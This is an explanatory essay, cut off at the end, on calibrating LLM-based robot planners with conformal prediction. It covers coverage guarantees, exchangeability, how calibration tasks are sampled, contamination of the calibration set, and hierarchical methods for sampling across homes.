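# Calibration tasks for conformal robot planners: where they come from, how many are needed, and when the guarantee stops holding

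## How a robot planner is calibrated and what exchangeability requires

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a set of answers, sized so that it contains the right one with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 85%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, credit the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. The method works with almost any model, and in 2023 roboticists began to apply it to robots that plan with a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text.

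An LLM-based robot planner takes an instruction in ordinary words and proposes what to do next. LLMs can produce false or unworkable plans with high confidence, and people can give instructions that fit more than one action. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second problem with a kitchen robot that is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire, so the robot should ask which one the user means. But a robot that asked about everything would be useless, so the hard part is deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

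KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues built at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. The user sets a target error rate, ε, which is the share of tasks the robot is allowed to fail. Princeton Engineering's *how do you make robot smarter* (2024) contrasts a surgical robot, which needs a much smaller ε, with one that tidies a living room. KnowNo then turns ε into a rule for asking, using a set of example tasks with known answers called the calibration set.

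### From an instruction to a question

The basic unit in this section is the scenario, which is a single task the robot encounters. A scenario consists of an environment (the room and the objects in it), an instruction, and the user's intended goal. The goal is listed separately because the instruction is often ambiguous. If there are two drawers and a user says "put the Coke in the drawer", meaning the top drawer gives a different scenario from meaning the other one, even though the environment and instruction are the same. The planner works from the environment and the instruction and never observes the goal directly.

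Ren and colleagues treat scenarios as draws from a probability distribution, the scenario distribution. They need to be able to sample from this distribution but don't need to know its form.

For each scenario, KnowNo first prompts the LLM with a description of what the robot sees, the instruction, and a few worked examples from other scenarios. The LLM writes four candidate next steps that differ in meaning. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. It then prompts the LLM again to choose the correct option by answering with a single letter. The probabilities the LLM assigns to the five letters are its confidences in the five options.

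The planner uses the probabilities of letters rather than whole sentences because the probability an LLM assigns to a sentence depends heavily on its length. Ren and colleagues tried sentence probabilities in a simulated table-top task with vague quantities ("a few blocks"), where the candidate steps varied most in length. The robot asked for help every time and had 4.06 options left on average, compared with 79% of the time and 2.17 options when it used letters.

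During calibration, somebody who knows the goal marks the correct option in each scenario. If none of the four written options is right, the correct label is the fifth. The scenario then gets a nonconformity score:

score = 1 − (confidence the planner gave to the correct option)

A high score means that the planner had low confidence in the correct answer. In an example from Ren and colleagues, an apple and a dirty sponge lie on a counter and the user says "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The LLM assigned a confidence of 0.56 to the correct action, putting the apple in the compost bin, so the scenario's score is 0.44. If the user had wanted the apple in the landfill bin, to which the LLM assigned 0.12, the score would have been 0.88.

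KnowNo computes a single threshold from the N scores of the calibration set. In a new scenario, the correct option is unknown, so the software computes the score each option would have if it were correct. The options that score at or below the threshold form the prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

In the microwave scenario, the planner assigned a confidence of 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 to putting the metal bowl there, 0.08 to moving the plastic bowl to the recycling bin, and 0.03 to moving the metal bowl to the landfill bin. The confidence cut-off was 0.21, equivalent to a threshold of 0.79 on the score. Both microwave options passed, so the robot asked "Which one, plastic or metal?" and the user chose the plastic one. With a cut-off of 0.43, only microwaving the plastic bowl would have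 passed, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. With a cut-off of 0.05, moving the plastic bowl to the recycling bin would also have passed.

The confidences need calibration because an LLM with 85% confidence need not be right 85% of the time. For this reason, a simpler rule that Ren and colleagues ran as a baseline, Simple Set, missed the target success rate in some settings. It takes the options in descending order of confidence until their confidences add up to more than 85%. Simple Set can also ask too many questions. In a task where a robot arm sorted toy food by a user's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%, it would have asked at 87% of the steps, while KnowNo hit the target and asked at 58%.

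### Nineteen scores and a threshold

The threshold is an order statistic, meaning the value at a certain place in a sorted list. With N calibration scenarios and target error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in place

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Take an invented calibration set of 19 scenarios with ε = 0.15. The place is 20 × 0.85 = 17, with nothing to round. Suppose the sorted scores are

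0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, **0.79**, 0.86, 0.93.

The 17th smallest is 0.79, so an option enters the prediction set if the planner gives it a confidence of at least 0.21, as in the microwave case.

Seventeen of the 19 calibration scenarios, or 89%, have scores at or below the threshold, but the guarantee is only 85%. The difference comes from the "+ 1" in the formula, which counts the new scenario along with the 19 calibration scenarios, and 17 out of 20 is 85%. Leaving out the "+ 1" would not change the threshold here, because 85% of 19, rounded up, is also 17. With 20 calibration scenarios, however, the same mistake would still select the 17th score, which gives coverage of only 17/21, or 81%. The correct formula selects the 18th score, which gives 18/21, just under 86%.

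### Why the new task is covered

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct option. The rest of the method depends on the argument for coverage.

The new scenario also has a score, computed for its correct option, although nobody knows it when the robot has to act. Together with the 19 calibration scores, this makes 20. If the 20 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then the new score has a probability of 1/20 of taking each rank from smallest to largest.

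If the new score is among the 17 smallest of the 20, at most 16 calibration scores lie below it, so it doesn't exceed the threshold, which is the 17th smallest calibration score, and the correct option passes. At rank 18, 19 or 20, at least 17 calibration scores lie below the new score, including the threshold, so the correct option fails. The correct option therefore enters the prediction set with probability 17/20, or 85%. For other values of N and ε, the probability is k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because k is rounded up.

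*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) states the same reasoning as a lemma. Since the new score is unknown, the lemma replaces it with infinity and computes the quantile of the resulting list. Raising a score that is already above the cut-off doesn't move the cut-off, so the replacement never changes whether the new score is above it.

Tied scores do not invalidate the coverage guarantee. Ties are plausible here because an LLM may assign a confidence of nearly 1 to the right answer in many simple scenarios. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) breaks ties at random, which makes the rank uniform again. A new score equal to the threshold passes however the tie is broken, so ties can only raise coverage.

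The argument does not depend on how good the planner is. Ren and colleagues tested this on tasks for a mobile robot in an office kitchen, at a target of 85%, by replacing their LLM (Google's PaLM-2L) with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a marked bias towards the options labelled D and E, whatever those options were. With help, it still chose correctly in 87% of scenarios, but its help rate was 86%, against 67% for PaLM-2L. Under conformal prediction, a bad planner meets the target by asking for help more often. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates accordingly call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, because although every score gives the same coverage, a poor one yields sets too large to be informative.

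The 85% is a marginal guarantee, which *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains is an average over the random draw of both the calibration scenarios and the next scenario. Someone who has collected one calibration set and plans to keep it would rather have a guarantee for that set. Ren and colleagues use such a calibration-conditional guarantee in their experiments. It requires a somewhat higher threshold on the score, by an amount that depends on N. The higher threshold lets more options into the prediction set, so the robot usually asks more questions.

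### Exchangeable and independent

The only assumption so far is exchangeability. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if its joint distribution (the probabilities of all combinations of values, in order) stays the same under every reordering. Barber explains this more simply in the tutorial *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*, saying that if someone were given the data in an unordered heap, every ordering would be equally likely to have been the real one.

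The more familiar assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., meaning that every item comes from the same distribution and none carries information about another. A program that builds each scenario afresh, picking the objects, instruction and goal at random from fixed lists, produces i.i.d. scenarios, which are always exchangeable.

Exchangeable tasks need not be independent. Suppose a household writes 20 tasks on cards, shuffles them, uses the first 19 for calibration and gives the robot the last. These draws are strongly dependent, because anyone who knows the whole list and has seen 19 cards knows the twentieth. They are still exchangeable. Each card is equally likely to be last, and if no two scores are equal, exactly three of the 20 cards have scores that would miss the threshold if drawn last. The chance of a miss is therefore 3/20, which matches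 the guarantee.

The card example also shows the limit of exchangeability. Once the 19 cards are on the table, the last task is settled, and the robot's prediction set either contains the correct action or does not. The 85% is a probability over shuffles and does not apply to this particular set of 19. A calibration-conditional guarantee therefore needs more than exchangeability. Ren and colleagues assume i.i.d. scenarios throughout, which is more than the basic marginal guarantee requires.

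Exchangeable items must be identically distributed but need not be independent, though only some kinds of dependence are allowed. Barber's example of data that are not exchangeable is a time series in which neighbouring values resemble each other, since shuffling it would change how it looks. A log of one robot's working day could easily have this pattern.

The rank argument needs exchangeable scores, and *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* obtains them from exchangeable data by applying the same fixed function to every item. For a robot planner, that function is the entire chain from scene description to confidence, including the LLM, both prompts and the worked examples in them. Whoever builds the calibration set should therefore freeze the chain before computing any scores. An engineer who keeps rewording the prompt until the planner does well on the calibration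 scenarios has fitted the chain to those scenarios but not to new ones. The calibration scores will then tend to be lower than a new scenario's score, so the new scenario will tend to rank too high. As a result, the threshold will admit too few options and the robot will ask for help too rarely.

Writers often call conformal prediction "distribution-free", a term that is easy to misread. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates use it to mean that the guarantee holds for any distribution of the data, even one that isn't smooth or doesn't follow a standard formula. The guarantee also holds at any sample size and for any model. This appeals to Barber because it ends a regress in which most statistical guarantees rest on assumptions, and the tests for those assumptions often rest on further ones.

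The guarantee allows the scenario distribution to have any shape, but the new scenario has to come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios. If the robot moves to a kitchen with different objects, the first premise of the rank argument no longer holds, yet the formula still produces a threshold with no sign that anything is wrong.

### From a covered option to a finished task

KnowNo scores a household task with several steps as one minus the lowest confidence that the planner gave to a correct action at any step. The robot then applies the resulting threshold at every step, and with probability at least 1 − ε, every step's prediction set contains the correct action.

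Coverage concerns how often the prediction set contains the correct option, and Ren and colleagues turn it into a guarantee of task success by considering three cases. If the set contains only the correct option, the robot carries it out. If the set contains the correct option and others, the robot asks and the person picks the correct one (or, where that is "an option not listed here", says what to do). If the correct option is missing, the task fails, because the robot either confidently does the wrong thing or asks and the person stops it after finding no suitable option. Only this last case counts against the 85% guarantee, and its probability is at most ε.

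This reasoning has two conditions that no calibration score measures. One is that the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues assume this in their experiments, but a helper who is distracted or misunderstands the question would add failures that the guarantee does not cover.

To finish a task, the robot must also carry out its plan successfully. When a robot arm sorted toy food, its gripping routine failed only once in 50 trials, so the arm finished the task in 74% of trials, close to the 76% in which the plan was correct. The mobile robot in the office kitchen completed its movements only about 86% of the time. KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of scenarios there, above the 85% target, but the robot finished the task in only 76%.

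## Where calibration tasks come from

KnowNo's 85% is a share of scenarios drawn from a distribution, so its meaning depends on how that distribution was chosen. The method only requires samples, but Ren and colleagues knew the distribution exactly in their experiments because they had defined it themselves.

A big advantage of writing the distribution is that a program can draw as many independent scenarios as needed, so the calibration and test scenarios are exchangeable by construction. But the written distribution may not resemble the tasks people will give the robot.

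### Filling in a template

The simplest way to generate tasks is to fill in a sentence template. In KnowNo's simulated table-top task, a robot arm faces three blocks and three bowls in three colours, at random positions. The goal, such as "move two blocks to the left of the green bowl", comes from a template with six slots: a verb (3 options), a quantity or colour (10), an object (2), a position (5), and the colour (3) and type (2) of a second object. This makes 1,800 combinations, including a few impossible ones such as putting the red block on the red block.

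The instruction is a looser version of the goal. Ren and colleagues set up three kinds of looseness and ran a separate experiment on each:

- Attribute: a block becomes a "cube" or a "square object", a bowl becomes a "receptacle", and blue becomes "navy".
- Numeric: two or three objects become "a few", "some" or "a handful of".
- Spatial: a direction becomes "near" or "next to", and left or right becomes "lateral to".

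With the same planner and the same 85% target, the robot asked for help in 18% of the attribute scenarios, 69% of the spatial ones and 79% of the numeric ones. A help rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which tasks it was measured on.

Ren and colleagues also published the sampling program, which is only a few lines long. It holds a list of possible environments and, for each goal, a list of instructions a user might give. To make a scenario, the program picks an environment, then a goal, then one of that goal's instructions, each time with equal probability.

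The order of these picks matters, even when the sampling is uniform. Suppose one goal has nine possible wordings and another has one. If the program first picks uniformly between the goals, each goal turns up half the time. If it picks uniformly from the ten pairs of goal and wording, the goal with nine wordings turns up 90% of the time.

Synonyms have a similar effect. The template's quantity slot has three entries for one object ("a", "one" and "a single of") but only two for two objects ("two" and "a pair of"). Drawing evenly from the slot's ten entries therefore produces requests for one object 30% of the time and for two objects 20% of the time, a difference that was probably unintended.

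### Requests written in advance

A template is too rigid for a kitchen, where requests differ in more than a few words. For their mobile robot, Ren and colleagues instead wrote a list of requests and published it as a text file. The environment has drawers, a microwave, a portable stove and three waste bins. The counter holds three objects chosen from a set of 18, which includes soft drinks, crisps, fruit, sponges and bowls. The requests fall into seven types, and the program picks each type with equal probability.

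| Type of request | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Single-label | "Bring me a Coke" | The Coke |
| Creative single-label | "I want a healthy fruit to munch on" | The apple |
| Multi-label | "Bring me a cola" | Coke or Pepsi |
| Creative multi-label | "Bring me something with a kick" | RedBull or jalapeño chips |
| Spatially ambiguous | "Put the Coke in the drawer" | The drawer the user has in mind |
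| Unsafe | "Place the bowl on the stove" | The bowl that can stand the heat |
| Winograd | "I don't want to use it for cleaning any more" | Throwing away the sponge, not the chips |

(The last type takes its name from Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to.)

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the creative requests, so two of the seven types contain an LLM's imitation of how people hint at what they want. This adds variety with little effort, but a resident who hints in some other way is outside the distribution.

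The designers also had to decide what the imaginary user wants. When the instruction is "Put the Coke in the drawer", the program chooses between the two drawers with equal probability. This assumes that people want each drawer equally often, and the assumption affects the threshold because the LLM has its own biases. In one published example with a similar request, KnowNo's prediction set contained only the top drawer, so the robot went ahead without asking. The user did mean the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attribute the narrow set to the LLM's bias towards it. The robot would serve a user who always keeps drinks in the other drawer worse than the even split suggests.

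The toy-food task simulates one invented user with fixed opinions on 28 toy items, who mostly likes healthy food but dislikes peaches. Each scene has three items, always a mixture of liked and disliked ones, and the LLM sees only ten of the user's preferences. The success rate therefore applies only to this user and doesn't measure how well the planner would guess the preferences of someone with different tastes.

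*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) starts from KnowNo's kitchen and table-top tasks and adds a kitchen set with more hazards. The additions include trays, pans and plates in various materials, along with phones, clothes, books, an oven, a deep fryer, a grill and a freezer. Some requests become clear once the planner considers safety, such as putting "the tray" in the oven when one tray is metal and the other plastic. Others stay ambiguous, such as the same request when either a glass tray or a metal tray would work. A few are dangerous under any reading, such as an explicit request to put a metal bowl in the microwave. KnowNo's unsafe requests usually had a safe reading, so this last group changes what can count as a correct answer.

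### Generators and simulated homes

A procedural generator builds each environment from random choices, which gives far more variety than a written list. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) used BabyAI-Text, which generates walled grid worlds with a six-by-six floor and describes them in words. The generator draws the number, colour and position of keys, balls, boxes and doors uniformly, and puts the robot in a random free cell. It then picks one of four kinds of mission with equal probability: go to an object, pick one up, pick one up and go to another, or put one next to another. At each step the LLM receives lines such as "You see a yellow ball 1 step left" and chooses among six basic actions, such as turning left or going forward.

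CoFineLLM's scenarios contain a mission, a set of skills, a limit on the number of steps and an environment, but no separate user's goal. The uncertainty is about whether the LLM can reach the ball, whereas much of the uncertainty in KnowNo is about what the person meant. A 95% target in the grid world covers navigation and sequencing, so a robot could meet it and still be very bad at interpreting vague requests.

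The mix of missions also affects the threshold. A mission's score comes from its worst step, so longer missions have more chances to get a high score. Half of the missions in this distribution involve two objects, and replacing them with simple "go to" missions would probably lower the threshold.

Simulated homes look more like the places where a household robot would work. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) tested S-ATLAS, a planner for robot teams, on household errands in the AI2-THOR simulator. The tasks involve 12 objects, such as apples, kettles, bread and knives, some of which may be inside a closed fridge or drawer. A typical mission is to take a tomato and an apple to the sink, and the kettle and the bread to the table. Some missions add a safety rule, such as that Robot 1 must never pick up a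 knife.

The 110 test scenarios had teams of 1, 3, 10 or 15 robots and up to ten errands each. Wang and colleagues generated a new calibration set for every test scenario and repeated the whole experiment 50 times, a procedure that closely matches the marginal guarantee. With GPT-3.5 as the LLM, 94.6% of plans were correct at a target of 90%, and 96.6% at a target of 95%.

Those averages combine a single robot on a short errand with a team of fifteen on a long one, and success could differ considerably between them. S-ATLAS also leaves out impossible missions, since it assumes that the robots can reach all the objects and have enough steps to finish. Real people sometimes ask for milk when there is none left. A simulator can supply a realistic fridge, but the designer still chooses the requests.

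### Requests from the people who will use the robot

Ren and colleagues imagine that future robots would instead collect calibration tasks in the home, by interacting with the person they are going to serve. That person would reveal their true intentions during collection. The 85% would then refer to that person's requests, in their own words and in roughly the proportions in which they make them, so a designer would not have to guess how often people mean the top drawer.

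An ordinary log of requests would not be enough. It records the instruction but often not the user's goal, which is why Ren and colleagues want the person to supply the goal. This is a form of labeling and takes extra work. A log also reflects what people thought the robot could do. Someone who has watched it drop a glass may stop asking for glasses, so the log will contain few of the requests they would make of a better robot. Collecting examples might also change how people talk, since someone who knows the robot is doing so may phrase requests more carefully than usual.

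Even so, a modest set of real requests seems to me a better guide to how a robot will do in a particular home than a large set from a template.

### What the proportions promise

Overall coverage is a weighted average. If a distribution has seven types of request, then

coverage = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + p₇c₇

where p is the share of each type and c is the coverage within it. The guarantee puts a floor under the sum and under none of the individual terms. In KnowNo's kitchen every share is 1/7, or 14.3%, which is slightly less than the permitted error rate of 15%. A planner could therefore fail on every single unsafe request, succeed on everything else, and still meet the target. Conformal prediction doesn't aim for that outcome, but the guarantee doesn't exclude it.

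Liang and colleagues measured how much the type of request matters by running KnowNo, with a target success rate of 85%, on 200 unambiguous and 200 ambiguous kitchen instructions. With GPT-3.5, the robot succeeded on 90.5% of the unambiguous instructions and 84.5% of the ambiguous ones. With GPT-4, the success rates were close (95% and 93.5%), but the robot asked for help on 36.5% of the unambiguous instructions and 85.5% of the ambiguous ones. The share of ambiguous requests therefore largely determines the help rate.

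Their hazard results are more worrying. With GPT-4, 7% of KnowNo's prediction sets included an unsafe option on the ordinary mixture of safe and hazardous kitchen tasks, but 64% did on a test set made up entirely of safety-critical scenarios. The success rate fell only from 84.5% to 83%, because it measures just whether the set contains what the user wanted. A person would have to notice the dangerous option when the robot asked for help.

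Equal shares of each request type work well in an experiment because every type appears often enough to compare planners, but they poorly reflect how people speak. In KnowNo's kitchen, one request in seven depends on interpreting a pronoun and another one in seven involves an unstated safety problem, while plain requests like "Bring me a Coke" are no more common than either. In most homes, most requests would surely be plain. A distribution with too many hard requests will usually make the robot ask for help more often than it needs to, and one with too few can push its success rate below the target.

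In a task with two robot arms, Ren and colleagues deliberately made all the instructions ambiguous. For example, a person might ask the robot to pass a mango without saying which side of the table they were on. At a target of 85%, the robot planned correctly in 84% of scenarios and asked for help in 92%. Because every instruction was ambiguous, the 92% shouldn't be used to predict how often the robot would ask for help in ordinary use.

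### Tasks the designer leaves out

Designers also shape the distribution by removing some scenarios. In the toy-food task with the real robot arm, the object detector often failed to distinguish items of similar dark colours, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues excluded scenarios with such items on the table together. They also put clear tape on some toys, including the donut and the waffle, so the suction gripper could hold them.

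This is legitimate, and they disclose it. But the guarantee then covers only tables where objects are easy to detect, so it no longer applies when a user puts the peanut butter next to the meat patty.

Calibration could instead include the pairs that the detector confuses, using whatever it reports. The LLM would then often receive a wrong description and would probably have low confidence in the correct action. The resulting higher scores could raise the threshold for every scenario, and the robot would then ask more questions, even on tables with no peanut butter. Leaving the pairs out keeps the help rate down but narrows the guarantee, which may be a good trade if the owner can keep such pairs apart in practice.

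### Keeping the planner's own examples out

Whoever builds the planner also needs example tasks for the prompt or for training. Those tasks must stay out of the calibration set, for the same reason that nobody should tune the prompt on that set.

The size of the damage is easy to work out in a bad case. Suppose that c of the N calibration scenarios also helped to build the planner, and that all c now score below the threshold. The threshold is the kth smallest score overall, so it is the (k − c)th smallest of the N − c clean ones. A new scenario is exchangeable only with the clean ones, and its chance of being covered is

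(k − c) / (N − c + 1).

With 19 calibration scenarios and k = 17, five contaminated scenarios reduce coverage from 85% to 12/15, or 80%. Ten reduce it to 7/10.

KnowNo's kitchen prompt contains four worked examples. If all four had also been among its 400 calibration scenarios, this formula would give a loss of less than 0.2 percentage points. At least one was not drawn from the stated distribution anyway, since it features a banana, which is not among the 18 objects.

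Overlap between the calibration tasks and the prompt's examples would do much more harm in Introspective Planning, because its prompt draws on a large store of solved tasks. For each task in the store, an LLM writes candidate plans, receives the correct options from a human, and writes an explanation of why they are correct. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three most similar stored instructions and adds those solved tasks to the prompt. If a calibration task were also in the store, the most similar entry would be the task itself, with its answer. If that happened for the whole calibration set, nearly all the scores would fall towards zero and the robot would almost never ask for help.

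Liang and colleagues report 400 tasks in the store and 400 in the calibration set, but elsewhere mention a "calibration or training dataset" of 400 examples, so the two sets may overlap. Their results suggest no serious leak occurred. With a target of 85%, the conformal version of their planner succeeded on 83% to 87.5% of the kitchen test tasks, depending on the task set and the LLM. A planner calibrated on its own stored answers should have fallen well short of the target.

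CoFineLLM has a subtler version of the problem. It fine-tunes the LLM, adjusting the model's weights on example tasks, to get smaller prediction sets. Every ten rounds of training, the software computes a threshold from a calibration set. The training then penalises cases where both the correct action and a wrong one pass that threshold. The weight updates use only the training tasks, so the calibration tasks influence the model only through the threshold, which is a single number.

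This influence is limited, but the finished model still depends on the calibration set. If the final threshold is then computed from the same set, the rank argument no longer strictly applies. Wang and colleagues note that the set used for fine-tuning can differ from the one used afterwards. On separate validation missions, the fine-tuned planner reached 98.7% coverage, above the 95% target. When a generator is available, drawing a new calibration set after training is the cautious choice.

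Calibration scenarios must be drawn separately from the prompt examples, but the two sets may overlap. If the list of requests is finite, independent draws will sometimes put the same scenario in both. This does no harm, because a new scenario has the same chance of matching a prompt example. Deleting all such matches from the calibration set, but not from the tasks the robot is given in use, makes the two distributions differ.

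### Writing the distribution down

A good description of the tasks tells a reader what "85%" means. For KnowNo's kitchen, it means roughly that the robot chooses the right action at least 85% of the time when three of 18 listed objects are on the counter, the request is drawn evenly from seven types, either drawer is equally likely to be the right one if the request doesn't specify, and a person answers the robot's questions correctly.

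Describing tasks only in prose tends to leave gaps. In their main text, Ren and colleagues give the colours of the simulated blocks as green, yellow and blue, but their appendix gives them as red, yellow and green and still lists "navy" as a rewording of blue. Liang and colleagues say they use the same template, but they allow "a few" and "some" in the goal itself, whereas Ren and colleagues use vague quantities only in the instruction. If the goal is to move "some" blocks, it isn't clear how many would count as correct. These slips are small, but two people rebuilding the task from the two descriptions would end up with different calibration sets.

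Anyone publishing or buying a calibrated planner should therefore want the sampling code, along with a description that covers:

- **The environments.** Which rooms and objects can occur, how many at once, and where. It should also say whether the planner gets its scene description from a real detector or from a simulator that knows the truth.
- **The requests.** The full list or template, and who wrote it. If an LLM wrote some of the requests, the model and the prompt belong here.
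- **The goals.** How the program or the person settles what the user wants when the words leave it open, and whose preferences these are.
- **The probabilities.** The share of each type of request, the order in which the program makes its choices, and the reason for the shares. "Uniform" is not enough without saying uniform over what.
- **The exclusions.** Every object, pair of objects or kind of request that the designer removed, including impossible requests, and why.
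- **The planner's own examples.** Which tasks went into the prompt, the store of solved tasks or the training data, and whether the calibration set came from a separate draw after the planner was frozen.

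## Whether to sample tasks, users or homes

Household tasks are clustered by home, because tasks from the same home share rooms, objects and the habits of the people who live there. For example, if an owner puts drinks in the bottom drawer and the LLM is biased towards the top one, that bias will affect every request to put a drink away. Whoever collects a calibration set therefore has to decide whether to sample tasks, users or homes at random.

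The coverage guarantee applies only to new draws of the unit that was sampled. Ren and colleagues drew the calibration scenarios for their mobile robot independently but set them all in the same office kitchen, so their 85% guarantee applies to new requests in that kitchen but not in other kitchens.

The right unit to sample depends on what will be new when the robot is in use. Sampling tasks is enough for someone who wants a robot for their own flat. A care home that keeps one robot in one building but admits new residents needs to sample residents. A manufacturer that sells to strangers needs to sample homes that resemble its customers' homes. Twenty homes belonging to the engineers' friends probably don't. The calculation is the same for users as for homes.

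### Three ways to collect 400 tasks

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, separate two problems that are easy to confuse: predicting a new observation on a subject already in the data, and predicting an observation on a new subject. For a robot, these become a new task in a known home and a new task in a new home. Three calibration sets of 400 tasks do very differently on them:

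| Calibration set | New task in a known home | New task in a new home |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks from one home | Guarantee for that home, from 400 scores | No useful guarantee |
| 20 tasks from each of 20 homes | Guarantee for each home, from its own 20 scores | Guarantee on average over homes, using a hierarchical method |
| One task from each of 400 homes | Guarantee on average over homes, but not for any particular one | Guarantee on average over homes, using the ordinary formula |

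With 400 tasks from one home and a target of 85%, the ordinary formula sets the threshold at the 341st smallest score, which works well for that home. But the tasks contain no information about how much homes differ, so they can't support a guarantee for another home.

If calibration uses one task from each of 400 homes, each task is drawn independently by picking a home and then one of its tasks. The robot's first task in a new home is drawn the same way, so the usual rank argument applies.

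The coverage calculation needs a small correction when the new task comes from one of the 400 calibration homes, because that home's own calibration task may resemble it. If we leave out that calibration task, the other 399 and the new task are exchangeable. The threshold is at least as high as the 340th smallest of the 399 remaining calibration scores, so coverage is still at least 340/400, or 85%. This is an average over homes, and one task per home isn't enough to identify the homes that are difficult for the planner.

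With 20 tasks from each of 20 homes, each known home can have its own threshold, the 18th smallest of its 20 scores. Dunn and colleagues call using only one subject's data the simplest approach. They show that data from the other subjects can improve the score without weakening the guarantee, as long as the threshold still comes from the subject's own data. A robot's designer could do something similar by putting tasks from the other 19 homes into the planner's prompt.

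### What clustering costs

Twenty tasks from one home tell us less about homes in general than 20 tasks from 20 homes. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per home and ρ is the correlation between two tasks from the same home. The formula follows from counting each task as 1 if its score is below some cut-off and 0 otherwise. If v is the variance of that number, a home's total has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, where the second term comes from the correlation between pairs of tasks. If the tasks were independent, the variance would be mv. The design effect is the first variance divided by the second, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

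With 20 tasks per home and a correlation of 0.2 between tasks in the same home, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 400 tasks therefore give about as much information as 400/4.8, or about 83, independent ones. The 0.2 is assumed, and the real correlation depends on the homes and the planner.

Having fewer effective tasks makes the threshold less reliable. The standard deviation of a calibration set's actual coverage around the target is about 1.8 percentage points with 400 independent tasks and about 3.9 points with 83 effective tasks.

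Collecting more tasks in the same homes helps little. Collecting 40 tasks from each of the 20 homes would double the work but raise the effective number of tasks only from 83 to 91. That number could not exceed 20/0.2, or 100, however many tasks were collected in those homes. Spreading the original 400 tasks over 40 homes would give 143 effective tasks, and spreading them over 100 homes would give 250. If a designer can visit a few more homes, that is usually better than making each visit longer.

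The effective number describes precision, and replacing N with 83 in the threshold formula would not restore the guarantee. Restoring it requires a method that accounts for which tasks share a home.

### Setting a threshold for new homes

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines the assumption that such methods need, called hierarchical exchangeability. Shuffling the homes, or the tasks within any home, leaves the joint distribution unchanged, but swapping tasks between homes may change it. A calibration task from the 20-home set isn't interchangeable with the first task in a new home, because the calibration task has 19 related tasks in the set and the new one has none.

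The simplest remedy is to draw one task at random from each of the 20 homes and discard the other 380. The 20 tasks kept and the new one all come from different homes, so they are exchangeable in the ordinary sense. The threshold is the 18th smallest of the 20 scores, and coverage is at least 18/21, or about 86%.

This wastes most of the data, and the result depends heavily on which tasks happen to remain. Dunn and colleagues simulated one data set with 100 groups of 100 observations and applied the method to that same data set 1,000 times. The lower end of the 90% prediction interval ranged from −3.6 to −1.7.

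They therefore also repeat the draw many times and average the results. Applied to a robot with 20 calibration homes, the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw one task from each home and count how many of the 20 scores are at least as high as the score of a candidate option. Add 1 and divide by 21. The result is a p-value, which is small when the option's score is unusually high.
2. Repeat this with fresh draws, for example 100 times, and average the p-values.
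3. Put the option in the prediction set if its average exceeds 0.15.

Dunn and colleagues proved coverage of only 1 − 2ε for this method, or 70% here, though coverage in their simulations was close to the 85% target. Lee and colleagues later proved the full 85%, provided the numbers of tasks per home are also exchangeable. Collecting the same number from every home satisfies this condition.

Double conformal, another method Dunn and colleagues propose, splits the 15% error allowance in half. It first finds a threshold within each home at a 92.5% target, then applies the same target to the list of home thresholds. With 20 tasks per home, the first step picks the highest score in each home, and with 20 homes, the second step picks the highest of those. The final threshold is therefore the highest of all 400 scores, so the robot would ask far more questions than it needs to.

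Dunn and colleagues get smaller prediction sets by pooling. For each possible cut-off, they find the share of scores at or below it in each home, average these shares over the homes, and take the lowest cut-off at which the average reaches 85%. If every home has the same number of tasks, this cut-off is the 340th smallest of the 400 scores. They prove that coverage approaches the target as the number of homes grows, but they don't prove that it reaches the target with 20 homes.

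Hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), Lee and colleagues' method, closes this gap by adding an imaginary 21st home whose scores are all infinite. This home represents the new one, as the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula represents the new task. Each home gets a weight of 1/21, split equally among its 20 tasks, so each task has a weight of 1/420. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 85%, which is the 357th smallest score because 85% of 420 is 357. Coverage is at least 85% and, if no two scores are equal, at most 85% plus 2/21, or about 94.5%.

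The same calculation shows why 400 tasks from one home are useless for new homes. Half of the weight then lies at infinity, so no finite score reaches 85%. Every option passes and the robot asks about everything. (At this target, HCP needs at least six homes.)

The ordinary formula would select the 341st score in the 20-home set, 16 places below the one used by HCP. Lee and colleagues' analysis of pooling implies that average coverage would still be at least 81%. Ignoring the clusters would therefore leave average coverage at most about four points short of the target here, but the shortfall could be larger with fewer homes.

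Lee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated numerical data with a target of 80%, running each setting 500 times:

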